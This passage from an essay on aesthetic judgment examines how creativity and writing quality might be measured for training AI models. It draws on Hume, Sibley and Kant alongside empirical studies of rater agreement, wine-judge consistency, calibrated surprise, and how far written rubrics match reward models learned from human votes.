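The result also depends on the comparison texts. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) scores a story's novelty from 0 to 2 by how far its main words differ from those of the whole set of stories. A story about tax law would presumably score well in a set of tales based on proverbs. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rates fluency, creativity and suitability for children. In both studies a program measures novelty and a judge supplies the equivalent of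 u. Padmakumar and colleagues report that their judge's scores correlated with people's at only 0.53 to 0.62.

### Calibrated surprise

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, claim to have found a measure that needs neither votes nor a list of criteria. They think good writing is hard to predict in advance but seems almost inevitable once we know everything the story has established. In their example, from the film *L.A. Confidential*, a detective insults a woman in a bar because he takes her for a prostitute who has had surgery to look like a film star, but she is the star. The mistake surprises the audience, but his character and earlier scenes have prepared for it.

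They express this as mutual information, a standard quantity in information theory:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

X is the writer's choice and Y is everything that constrains it, including character, plot, diction and theme. H(X) is the uncertainty about the choice before we know those constraints, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know them. We can measure the surprise of a single choice in bits, where each halving of its probability adds one bit. Suppose an ending has a probability of 1 in 1,024 without the context and 1 in 2 with it. Its surprise falls from 10 bits to 1, so the context accounts for 9 bits. The context accounts for none of the surprise of a cliché that has a probability of 1 in 2 either way, or of a random string that is equally improbable in both cases.

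This improves on counting new phrases because it gives nonsense no credit. To test it, Zou and Xu took 20 passages of published fiction in Chinese and English, and a team member with more than 20 years' experience as a writer wrote a flatter version of each. In a passage by Stephen King, for instance, a woman's "bolt of fright" became "a little bit tired". The researchers then used a small language model, Qwen1.5-7B, to estimate how predictable each version was with and without the preceding text. In all 20 pairs, the preceding text improved the model's predictions more for the original than for the flatter version. The average improvement was 0.69 bits per token (a word or part of a word) for the originals and 0.32 for the flatter versions.

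The result is weaker than a score of 20 out of 20 makes it seem. The formula measures how closely a passage connects with its context, and the reviser deliberately weakened that connection in each passage. No independent readers compared the versions. The test therefore shows only that the program can detect this kind of damage. To show that it measures quality, the researchers would need passages that other people had ranked, including bad ones that fit their context closely.

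The figures also conflict with part of the theory. Zou and Xu hold that choices which satisfy every constraint must be surprising out of context. They say that the original was less surprising than the flatter version in "a small number of pairs", but their table shows this in 10 of the 20. The mathematics also doesn't show that such choices must be surprising. If the constraints leave only one possible choice, H(X|Y) is zero and I(X;Y) equals H(X), but H(X) may be small, as when a bridegroom says "I do" because he has almost no alternative and everyone expects it.

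Zou and Xu could answer that such a scene doesn't satisfy the constraints of character or theme. They say something similar about the well-made play, a formulaic kind of nineteenth-century drama, which they consider precise in its plot but hollow in its characters. But calling a character hollow is a judgment of taste. If a critic can add a missing constraint whenever a predictable work seems mediocre, no mediocre work can count against the theory.

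The definition of Y has the same problem. A choice is calibrated when the author's intention, the reader's "reasonable expectation" and the logic of reality all support a positive verdict on it. The probabilities are those of an ideal reader with "complete aesthetic decoding ability". This reader is a version of Hume's true judge, and we need to know whose expectations are reasonable before we can calculate anything. An admirer of Ogilby and an admirer of Milton would apply Y differently. The researchers replace the ideal reader with Qwen, which makes the calculation possible but rewards repetition. A striking paragraph copied from a novel's first chapter into its tenth would score very well, because it is hard to predict on its own and easy to predict from a text that already contains it.

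### Whether creativity needs an agent

Some philosophers think all these definitions leave out how the work came about. Berys Gaut imagines someone accidentally knocking over paints in a studio, so that they spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful, original picture. Gaut says this person has not been creative, because the picture was pure luck. By Simonton's formula, the accident could score close to 1, since nobody would have thought of the picture or known that it would work. Simonton does set p and v to 0 for Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin, which began when mould contaminated a dish. But Fleming noticed that the mould was killing bacteria and understood that this might matter.

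That kind of noticing is part of what Gaut calls flair, which consists of purpose, understanding, judgment and the ability to evaluate the work as it proceeds. In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes also argue that creativity requires agency, because to call something creative is to praise someone, and we don't praise people for what they aren't responsible for. In their example, Maggie calls a Jackson Pollock painting creative. When a friend asks why, she will probably describe how Pollock dripped and threw the paint, as well as how the canvas looks. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, Stokes and Paul apply the argument to pictures by AI systems, which may be new and valuable without being creative.

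Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, reply that the case for this requirement rests mostly on intuitions about how people use the word, and that usage is changing. They found that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017. That is weak evidence because, as they admit, people also use the phrase to deny that AI is creative, and it may sometimes just name a type of software. Their proposal is better. They think that when we call someone creative, we infer an ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things. A person's intentions are good evidence of that ability but not a necessary part of it. This would explain the spilled paint, since one lucky accident doesn't show that its cause could produce another good picture.

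Both sides of this dispute need taste. Flair, in Gaut's account, includes the ability to judge how the work is going, and Pearson and colleagues include "valuable" in their definition of creative ability. Agency also doesn't determine how good the result is. The accidental picture is beautiful by hypothesis, and many paintings made deliberately are bad. As with achievement, a reader may stop calling a poem creative when she learns that a machine wrote it, yet still think it is good. A developer who asks raters which of two texts is "more creative" may therefore get answers about the author as well as the text.

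Alison Hills and Alexander Bird offer a definition of creativity that avoids taste by dropping the condition of value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, they imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to make them suffer. It is useless even for torture, but they think it may still be creative if it is new and its maker produced it in the right way. Gaut instead says that a creative thing must be good of its kind, so an effective torture device can qualify although it is evil. But readers disagree about whether a poem is good of its kind. Hills and Bird's definition avoids that disagreement, but it allows a very creative poem to be very bad.

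## Whether qualified judges agree

Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of qualified judges, so it requires them to mostly agree. A relativist expects some careful, well-read people to keep disagreeing, and a realist can accept that unless those people often disagree about works that differ greatly in merit. Researchers have measured expert agreement in several arts, but the figure they usually report overstates it.

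### Three parts of a rating

Suppose many readers score many poems, and we have corrected for some readers giving everything high marks. The remaining differences between scores have three sources. Shared taste is what readers in general think of a poem. Private taste is the lasting difference between one reader's opinion of it and the general opinion. Error is whatever would change if the reader scored the same poem again on another day. Say that shared taste accounts for 0.3 of this remaining variance, private taste for 0.4 and error for 0.3.

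Two readers have only shared taste in common, so their scores correlate at 0.30, which is the reliability of a single rating. Averaging improves this because private tastes and errors partly cancel out. The reliability of the average of n readers is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/n).

The reliability of the average score is 0.3/0.37, or 0.81, for ten readers and 0.98 for a hundred. Psychologists usually regard 0.8 as good, but 0.81 means only that the average scores from a second panel of ten similar readers would correlate at 0.81 with the first panel's. If scores follow a bell curve, the two panels would rank a random pair of poems the same way about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for two individual readers and 50% by chance.

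So a reliable panel can consist of people who mostly disagree. Its reliability also can't tell us why they disagree:

| Shared taste | Private taste | Error | Correlation between two readers | Reliability of ten readers' average | Correlation between one reader's scores on two occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

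In the population with no private taste, people disagree because they report a shared taste badly, whereas in the one with no error, each person knows exactly what she likes and most of her taste is her own. Hume could accept the first, since better conditions might make its members agree, but the second looks like what a relativist would expect. The two differ only in the last column, and filling it in requires asking each person twice, as with votes on pairs of poems. Spangher and colleagues, for example, combined noise and personal preference in a single term when they modelled what editors and voters choose, so their model can't distinguish a reader with unusual taste from a careless one.

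### What a panel of poets can establish

Psychologists who study creativity often use the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. She defined a product as creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. In a typical study, people make collages or write short poems, and experts in the field rate the work. The experts work separately, see the products in different orders, and use their own idea of creativity rather than a definition from the researcher.

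*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on how well people agree, including two from studies of this kind. In a 2008 study, James Kaufman and others had ten poets rate 205 poems, and the panel's reliability was 0.83. By the formula above, this implies a correlation of about 0.33 between two individual poets, close to the invented example. The panel's combined rating is therefore a much better guide to what poets in general think of a poem than any one member's rating. In a 2004 study, John Baer and others found higher agreement, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79 between pairs of experts rating students' writing. The students may have differed more in basic skill, which would make their work easier to rank.

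Spangher and colleagues also list an experiment in which 66 people judged how sarcastic a synthetic voice sounded. A single listener's reliability was 0.15, but the panel's was 0.92. The panel's figure alone would make sarcasm seem easier to hear than it was.

Amabile's method works well for its usual purpose of comparing groups, such as children who expect a prize and children who don't. It gives less support to a standard of taste. Ten poets from the same few writing programmes might agree because they can all see what is good or because their teachers admired the same books, and the panel's reliability would be high either way.

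### The same wine three times

Hume's example of delicacy was a pair of wine tasters, and wine is one of the few fields where someone has tested whether expert judges agree with themselves. Robert Hodgson, a winemaker and retired professor, persuaded the California State Fair to let him test its judges from 2005 to 2008. Each panel tasted a set of about thirty wines without seeing the labels, and some of the wines were served three times from the same bottle.

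Only about one judge in ten scored the same wine within a single medal range all three times. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine a bronze on one tasting and a gold on another. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. Judges who did well one year often did no better than average the next, so Hodgson hadn't found a few true judges among many poor ones.

In 2009 he compared the results of 13 American competitions. Of 2,440 wines that entered more than three of them, 47% won a gold medal somewhere, but 84% of those winners received no award in at least one other competition. Much of this variation was error rather than a difference in taste between panels. The competition results alone could not show this, but the repeated pours do, because a judge with unusual but consistent taste would have given the same wine the same medal each time.

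These results are a reason to distrust wine medals, but they are weaker evidence against Hume. A person who tastes dozens of wines in a day hardly has the calm and attention that Hume asks for, and can't return to a wine as a critic can return to a poem. Competitions also receive mostly competent wines. The judges might have done much better at telling a fine wine from a very bad one, which is closer to Hume's comparison of Milton and Ogilby.

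### Private taste in pictures and books

There is good evidence that much of the disagreement about pictures is lasting. *Beautiful secrets* (2022), a proposal to verify computer users by their taste in images, depends on this. It cites an experiment in which shared taste accounted for about a third of the variance in ratings of natural landscapes and a fifth in ratings of building exteriors.

In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) detected private taste without asking anyone the same question twice. In one dataset, 553 people rated artworks in 26 styles. A work's average rating correlated at 0.44 with the ratings of a person new to the predictive model. Once the model had learned from 100 of that person's ratings, its predictions for other works correlated at 0.58 with the person's ratings. Random errors in rating one work can't help predict the rating of another,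 so part of what looked like noise was taste. The improvement in prediction gives a minimum for private taste, because people may also have lasting opinions that their other ratings don't predict.

These people differed mainly in how much they liked abstract art. Most leaned toward figurative works, and 28% leaned toward abstract ones. Their preferences had a single peak, with most people near the middle, rather than splitting into two groups. This is awkward for theories like Goldman's, which make quality relative to kinds of taste, because someone would have to decide where in this continuous range one kind ends.

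The amount of private taste also depended on who was rating. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the same artworks, knowing a student's earlier ratings helped only a quarter to a third as much. Higashi could not determine whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale caused the difference. So the private share of taste is not fixed, even for one set of pictures. Most of these raters were not experts, so none of this directly concerns Hume's judges.

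Rosenbusch and Korthals analysed 624,320 book reviews and found that reviews of popular books carried much more information about the reviewer than about the book. Experienced reviewers agreed with one another only somewhat more than casual readers did. Hume would have predicted that they would agree more, though he would probably have hoped for a larger difference. Editors had accepted all the books, and people mostly choose books they expect to like, so the reviews contain few of the easy comparisons on which he thought everyone would agree. Having written many reviews also doesn't show that a reviewer has good taste.

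### Designers at three stages of a job

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement among experts is often worth keeping. They recruited 28 professionals, including web designers and video editors, to judge AI systems' work in five fields, with a panel of five for each task. The judges compared four systems' answers to a request without knowing which system made which, then rated each answer for how well it followed the request, how usable it was and how good it looked. The requests covered three stages of a job: finding an idea, making a mock-up and refining it.

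The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all judges rank the systems identically. With five judges, random rankings would average about 0.2. Converting W into the average correlation between two judges' rankings makes it easier to compare with the other figures in this section.

| | Ideas | Mock-up | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images: W | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
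| Advertising images: implied correlation between two judges | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Landing pages: W | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Landing pages: implied correlation between two judges | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Hopkins and colleagues conclude that professionals agree about competence but disagree about taste. As the advertising images neared completion, judges agreed more and talked more about things they could check, such as typography, which came up in 3% of comments on ideas and about 34% of comments on refinements. With landing pages, the web pages a visitor sees first, one system's early ideas stood out. By the last stage, all four systems were producing pages that worked, and judges increasingly cited personal preference as the reason for their choices. Judges also agreed more about whether an image followed the request than about how it looked.

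This is plausible, and it fits Hodgson's finding that judges are more consistent about what they dislike. But the fall in agreement about landing pages has another explanation. If four pages are almost equally good, judges with the same taste will rank them differently because of small errors, and by the refinement stage the systems' ratings no longer differed significantly. To show that the remaining disagreement came from differences in taste, the researchers would have to bring the judges back a month later and see whether each still preferred the same page.

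The researchers also calculated a second measure of agreement for each system at each stage, on which 0 is the level expected by chance. Of the 60 results, 37 were below 0.2 and 12 were negative. As the researchers acknowledge, though, the panels were very small. Five judges can show that one system is much worse than the rest, but they are too few to measure precisely how much designers' tastes differ.

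### Agreement about jokes, stories and scripts

The figures Spangher and colleagues tabulate come from many studies. In 2024 Tuhin Chakrabarty and others had experts apply fourteen pass-or-fail tests of craft to 48 stories. Ori Amir and others asked comedians how original some jokes were, and J. A. Meaney and others collected ratings of how funny and how offensive short texts were. Franklin Leonard reported how closely readers' scores agree at the Black List, a service that evaluates unproduced screenplays. Van der Wal and others trained people to mark which television scenes contained parody.

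| What people judged | Who judged it | Agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a scene contains parody | 3 trained coders | 0.82 | van der Wal |
| Whether a story handles its theme well | 3 experts per story | 0.66 | Chakrabarty |
| How offensive a text is | 20 people per text | 0.52 | Meaney |
| Whether a story is coherent | 3 experts per story | 0.27 | Chakrabarty |
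| How good a screenplay is | Black List readers | 0.29 to 0.37 | Leonard |
| How original a joke is | 3 comedians | 0.19 | Amir |
| How funny a text is | 20 people per text | 0.12 | Meaney |

People seem to agree more about what a work contains than about how good it is, as Sibley's distinction between aesthetic judgments and verdicts would lead us to expect. But there are exceptions. Experts agreed quite well about theme, which takes judgment, and poorly about coherence, which seems easier to check. Meaney's ratings allow the cleanest comparison because people rated the same texts for offensiveness and humor. They agreed far more about whether a text was offensive than about whether it was funny.

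People can share a sense of humour despite these low figures. If agreement between individuals is 0.12, the average of twenty people's ratings would still have a reliability of about 0.73. The figures are hard to compare because the studies used different statistics and agreement rises when the works differ more in quality. The trained coders worked from written definitions, which critics usually don't have. Leonard's figures come from the Black List's own post, which was not peer reviewed. A language model searched for the studies, so it may have missed some, but the researchers checked the statistics against the original papers.

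### When experts and other readers part

Hume's theory requires experts to agree, and it also implies that they notice things other readers miss. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared how experts and lay readers judged the same texts. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, to imitate well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, did the same task from the same instructions and examples. The writers then judged the passages as experts, though never their own work, alongside 131 college-educated readers without this training. No judge knew which passages were human. Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

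| | Experts preferred the human passage | Lay readers preferred the human passage |
|---|---|---|
| Models given instructions and examples (150 pairs) | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o trained further on each author's books (90 pairs) | 37.8% | 31.1% |

Experts and lay readers disagreed sharply about the prompted models' writing. After the researchers trained GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, both groups preferred its passages to the human ones. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that this training removed the clichés and overwrought phrases that had let experts recognise weaker machine prose.

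The experts' reversal is good evidence that they were responding to the writing. If they had just wanted to defend human authors and could recognize machine writing, they would have kept choosing the human passages. They also agreed with one another fairly well (0.41 to 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance), while lay readers barely did (0.07 to 0.22). Experts discussed narrators, imagery and syntax, and sometimes two of them independently singled out the same image. Lay readers more often praised clear, easy-to-follow writing. One complained about the "so unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author famous for long sentences.

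It is less clear that lay readers came to share the experts' opinion. They chose the machine's passage in 56% of pairs before the machine's extra training and in 69% after it, and the first figure could easily be chance. They may have agreed with the experts for their own reasons. Because lay readers agreed so little with each other, the majority vote of five readers was often close to random. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so we can't tell whether they had firm personal tastes or hardly any preference at all.

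The result supports Hume's claim that practice makes judges' verdicts more alike, but his critics can explain it too. These experts were between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and had mostly attended similar programmes. Bourdieu would expect people with such similar backgrounds to agree. A better test would add equally accomplished writers who had learned their craft in Lagos or Seoul, or by working at a newspaper. If they agreed with the American graduates rather than the lay readers, shared schooling would be a much weaker explanation.

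### Whether time tests a work or only makes it familiar

Experts in one place and time may share a fashion, which is why Hume appeals to works that have pleased people for centuries. But people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, even without learning anything about them, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. If this effect explains why people still admire Homer, his long success is evidence only that people kept reading him.

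James Cutting tested this idea in a 2003 experiment. He paired 66 paintings from Gustave Caillebotte's collection with 66 similar ones from elsewhere and counted how often each appeared in books in Cornell University's library. Adults tended to prefer the painting in each pair that appeared in more books, but young children didn't. When Cutting showed students the paintings in class, for only a couple of seconds at a time and without comment, they lost their preference for famous Impressionist paintings.

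The children's indifference fits the mere exposure explanation, since they had seen few art books, but it fits Hume's account equally well, since children lack practice. The classroom result is harder for Hume to explain, because a few seconds of viewing cancelled out a preference that might have passed for good taste. However, all the paintings were by accomplished artists working in similar styles, so Cutting had removed most of the differences in merit that the test of time is supposed to detect.

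In a 2013 study, Aaron Meskin and colleagues repeatedly showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade and by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter. The students came to like the Kinkade paintings less, but their liking for the Millais paintings showed no such decline. This contrast fits Hume's warning that showy work soon becomes tiresome.

Kinkade's cottages also look much alike, and the students saw more of his pictures than of Millais's. They may have grown tired of cottages rather than learned to see what was wrong with the paintings. Repeating the experiment with a varied set of bad paintings and a monotonous set of good ones, such as Monet's haystacks, would separate the two explanations.

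If Meskin's result holds up, the test of time works better as a filter than as a ranking. It can eliminate pictures that people tire of, but Cutting's experiment suggests that the fame of those that survive may depend heavily on which ones publishers happened to print. A filter is enough to support Hume's comparison of Milton with Ogilby, but not Windsor's defence of Hume, if he wants to use the works that lasted to draw fine distinctions between critics.

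### Results that would favour Hume, realism or relativism

A single experiment could test these views more directly than existing experiments do. Researchers would take fifty unfamiliar poems, secretly damage a few lines in some of them, and remove the authors' names. Forty experts from several literary traditions would each read all fifty and say how much they liked each poem and, separately, how good it was. A month later they would read and judge the poems again, then read one another's reasons and give a final verdict.

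| Result | View it would favour | What an opponent could still say |
|---|---|---|
| Experts from different traditions come to like the same poems as they reread them | Hume | A realist could say that they like the same poems because they have detected the same quality |
| Experts go on liking different poems but agree about which are good, and independently find the same damage | Realism | They may have learned the same rules about what to call good |
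| Each expert gives steady answers, but experts still differ about which poems are good after hearing one another's reasons | Relativism | A realist could say that some of them are missing something |
| Experts contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another | None of the three | The experts may have been tired, or the poems too similar |

The separate question about liking matters because Hume bases a judge's verdict on her pleasure. If experts' pleasures differed widely while their verdicts agreed, the verdicts would have to be based on something else, most obviously a quality in the poems. Relativism requires each judge's answers to be stable over time, because a person who changes her mind every month has no settled taste for truth to be relative to.

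The gaps in merit between the poems would also have to vary. Hume expects disagreement between close rivals, so an admirer of his could dismiss any awkward result by saying that the poems were close. The damaged lines prevent this because researchers know, without asking the judges, that a version with ten spoiled lines is farther from the original than a version with one. Hume and the realist both predict that disagreement will almost vanish as the damage increases. If a substantial group of experts consistently preferred the version with ten spoiled lines, and could explain why, the relativist would have the better case.

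## Whether good judgment can be written down as criteria

Forty experts could agree on the quality of all fifty poems and still be unable to explain why the good ones are good. If they could write their criteria down as rules, a developer would hardly need them, because a cheap model could apply the rules to a million poems. Otherwise, the developer has to keep asking people, or train a model on their choices and hope it learns what they couldn't explain.

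Developers already use written criteria in training, a method called rubrics as rewards. One model checks another's stories against each criterion in a rubric, and the points replace a reward model's score. Anyone can read a rubric, so an editor can delete a criterion she dislikes, which she can't do with a reward model fitted to votes. But a story earns no points for a merit that the rubric leaves out.

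Sibley and Kant would both expect a rubric to leave something out. Sibley argued that no list of ordinary features guarantees grace, and Kant argued that judgments of beauty don't rest on a concept we could apply as a test. A developer only needs to predict people's choices, so she should ask how much less accurate a rubric is than a model trained on those choices.

### Programs, criteria and examples

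Spangher and colleagues measured this difference using 2.8 million texts. They didn't ask anyone for ratings. They collected 317 million judgments that people had already made, such as votes for stories, editors' selections and decisions to accept a paper, and turned them into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, from fiction and jokes to mathematics and law. They built three kinds of predictor:

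1. Programs that compute something from the text, such as whether a story's paragraphs and verbs suggest rising action.
2. The same programs plus criteria stated in words, which a language model scores. For stories, these include whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the text aloud.
3. A full model, which is a language model trained on the texts and the choices. It can also use the criteria's scores, but nobody tells it what else to look for.

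The articulability gap is the part of a shared preference that a model can learn from examples but that no list of stated criteria predicts. Its size is how much better the full model predicts the preference than the stated criteria do.

One task uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from a suggested idea. A story counted as popular if its score in readers' votes was at least 10, and the researchers balanced popular and unpopular stories for length. They reported accuracy as AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen unpopular one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. The criteria scored 0.665, ranking about two pairs in three correctly, and the full model scored 0.792, or about four in five.

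Guessing scores 0.5, so Spangher and colleagues subtract that from the scores for the criteria (0.665) and the full model (0.792) before dividing: (0.665 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57. In predicting preferences among crowd-rated stories, the criteria therefore achieve 57% of the full model's improvement over guessing.

| What the predictors had to predict | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share that criteria capture |
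|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' votes for stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| How often researchers cite a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Readers' votes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Which answer the asker of a maths question accepts | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| An annual best-of list of very short stories | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | No gap |

The researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to capture in written criteria, but criteria about comic technique, such as misdirection, worked well. People agree little about what is funny, but vote totals average out much of the difference in individual taste.

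The percentages depend on the full model as well as the criteria. If a better model reached 0.85 on the stories, the criteria's share would fall to 47%, even though the criteria would predict the votes as well as before.

The missing gap in the last row is also only weak evidence that editors, unlike crowds, follow rules they could write down. The row covers the Wigleaf Top 50, which a guest editor chooses from a longlist each year. There were only 1,568 stories to learn from, all of them good enough to make the longlist, and the full model did slightly worse than the criteria. Neither predicted the editors' choices well, so both may have missed much of what went into those choices.

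### Criteria that nobody has found

Spangher and colleagues tested whether the gap for crowd-rated stories existed only because the list of criteria was too short. They had language models propose more criteria in repeated rounds until new ones stopped helping. The AUC rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144.

To estimate what further searching would add, they used capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count species. If most of the butterflies in a biologist's latest catch belong to species she has already recorded, few species are probably left to find. In the final round for stories, about 37% of the proposed criteria were new. The search had raised the AUC by 0.015 in total, so the estimated limit on what remained was

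0.015 × 0.37/0.63 ≈ 0.009.

That would close very little of a gap of 0.127. But the estimate assumes that a search finds the most useful criteria first, and the evidence for this is mixed. The researchers state that the assumption held in all 30 checks against the results of later rounds, but their detailed table shows that it held in 18 and was borderline in 2. Most of the failures came early in a search, when little information was available.

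A more serious problem appeared when the researchers added criteria found by other researchers' methods. The AUC for stories rose to 0.703, an increase about four times the estimated limit. Such additions exceeded the limit in ten of the thirteen tasks where they could compare the two. With the extra criteria, the articulable share of the story votes is about 70% rather than 57%, so a gap remains, but it is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

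No fiction editor wrote any of the rubrics for the study. The search drew on thousands of published criteria, including professional guidance and forum rules, but an editor who knew the forum might have thought of something better. Two people read texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria, and tried to say what these texts had in common. They mentioned clear writing, twists and novelty. Attempts to turn such observations into new criteria closed at most 0.025 of the gap.

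### What the full model may have learned

Votes record what people chose, which can differ from what is good. A popular genre attracts votes for mediocre stories, and a model trained on votes can learn to recognise the genre. Spangher and colleagues found 70 features of the story data that might mislead the full model in this way. When they subtracted everything these features could predict, the full model's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737. When they gave the same features to the criteria-based predictor, its AUC rose only to about 0.69. The known confounds therefore explain some, but not all, of the gap between the two models on stories.

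The results were weaker for other tasks. In ten of the thirteen tasks where the researchers subtracted the effect of length, doing so removed the full model's whole advantage. They consider this test too harsh because a longer story can also be a better one, so the subtraction also removes differences in quality that go with length. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't explain the model's advantage in those ten tasks. Even for stories, the data didn't identify the writers, so the full model may have learned to recognise the style of those whose fans always vote for them.

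The size of the gap also depends on which model applies the criteria. When five models scored stories on the same 45 criteria, the AUC ranged from 0.619 to 0.660. Programs alone got 0.612, so the criteria added almost nothing when the weakest model applied them.

In a companion study, Spangher and colleagues tested how well language models can pass about 1,200 concepts to one another. One model labelled texts by a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw only the labelled texts and wrote its own description of the concept. The researchers then checked whether the two descriptions led to the same labels on new texts. The models could pass on the concept of a surprise ending but not "comic voice", and the researchers' projections suggest that larger models will have the same trouble. Yet people agreed at least moderately on 76% of the concepts that models couldn't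 pass on, so a criterion that fails between models may still work for human raters.

The wording of the criteria matters to Sibley's argument too. "The rhythm holds" isn't an ordinary feature in Sibley's sense, because it takes taste to hear whether a rhythm holds. A model that applies this criterion well has already learned some of the taste that the rubric was supposed to replace. The programs are closer to features that anyone could check, and they capture only 37% of the predictable preference for stories.

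### Choosing from machine-written stories

Spangher and colleagues also used each predictor to choose from a pool of responses to each prompt. The pool combined the human responses with 18 that three language models wrote under varied instructions, such as to write casually or with literary ambition. On average, the full model's top choice ranked at about the 70th percentile by the criteria, while the criteria's top choice ranked only at about the 60th percentile by the full model. Choosing by the criteria therefore seems to lose more of what the full model has learned than choosing by the full model loses of what the criteria capture.

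For a prompt about a necromancer, the story ranked highest by the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with plenty of escalation and payoff. The full model's top-ranked story was a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue. Across all 7,236 generated stories, the criteria also favoured payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext and ambiguity.

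No person judged these stories, so we don't know which favourites were better. The full model learned from human writing and may misjudge machine prose. The asymmetry is also partly built in, because the full model can use the criteria's scores as well as what it alone has learned. The results for human stories are better evidence because the researchers knew how people had voted. When the predictors chose different stories for the same prompt, the full model picked the voters' favourite about one and a half times as often as the criteria did.

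The researchers did not train a writing model against the rubric, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rubric's omissions would matter in training, where selection is stronger.

### Pairs without obvious errors

Learning from examples can also fail. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested existing reward models on 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, after screening out responses with serious errors. Four standard reward models, which give each text a single score, chose the better text only 52.7% of the time on average. Reward models reach 95%, however, on a well-known test that emphasises factual mistakes, unsafe answers and failures to follow instructions. Ying and colleagues conclude that such models have mostly learned to detect errors.

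That is probably right about these four, though the average should be read with caution. One was built for mathematics, but leaving it out raises the average only to about 54%. Two models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake. Another got 62.6% on the English pairs, which is far too high to be luck.

Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 with a written rubric. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least a point. This rule removed the pairs that most divided readers, so the benchmark can't measure how much taste people share. It also makes the low scores on the benchmark more striking, because the better English texts averaged 2.9 points and the worse ones 1.6, a difference that a competent judge should notice. The paired texts were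 supposed to be similar in length, but the better English texts averaged 1,450 words and the worse ones 840. The pairs also include résumés, advertisements and product manuals as well as poems and fiction.

A reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing got 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese ones, but two similar models got only 50% to 63%, and general-purpose models designed to reason at length did no better than others. Stating reasons therefore doesn't seem to reliably improve judgment. The annotators had also spent eight hours learning to apply a rubric, so a model that reasons in similar terms may be good at reproducing rubric-based choices, which isn't quite the same as being good at judging writing.

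### What would vindicate rules

Suppose an experienced editor writes a rubric that takes no taste to apply, and a patient person with no interest in poetry uses it to score new poems. To show that good judgment can be written down as criteria, those scores would have to predict qualified readers' verdicts as well as one such reader's verdicts predict another's. The rubric would also have to stay accurate when its scores were used as a reward to train a model. If the model's poems scored higher and higher while qualified readers liked them less, the rubric would describe features that good poems usually have, but not what makes them good.

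Sibley would be vindicated if qualified readers kept agreeing and a model trained on their verdicts could predict them, but every written rubric predicted them much less accurately, however many criteria people added. A sharper test would be to find a one-word change that experts independently say ruins a poem but that leaves its rubric score the same. The rubric's editor could add a criterion to cover that case, but Sibley would expect another small change to ruin the next poem without affecting its score.

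The full model's success with Reddit stories falls short of this, because the votes came from ordinary readers. It also doesn't show that taste follows no rule, since the full model is itself a program, and someone could in principle print out the roughly eight billion numbers that determine its scores. Sibley can accept this, as long as nobody can turn those numbers into instructions that a person without taste could follow.

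Kant's position is harder to test because predicting people's verdicts wouldn't refute it. A person with a perfect rubric would know which poems other people find beautiful, but on his view she wouldn't have judged any of them until she had felt the pleasure herself. A rubric would refute him only if its score obliged a reader to call a poem beautiful even when it gave her no pleasure.

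## What each view implies for choosing raters

A developer has to choose raters even if nobody has settled what makes a story good, and her choice can determine what kind of story her model learns to write. Suppose she asks three critics and seven ordinary readers to give each of three stories a score out of ten, and also scores the stories herself with a rubric.

| | Story A | Story B | Story C |
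|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' scores | 4, 5, 4 | 9, 8, 9 | 6, 7, 6 |
| Readers' scores | 8, 8, 7, 8, 9, 8, 8 | 5, 4, 9, 5, 4, 9, 5 | 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 6, 7 |
| Critics' average | 4.3 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| Readers' average | 8.0 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Rubric | 6 | 5 | 9 |
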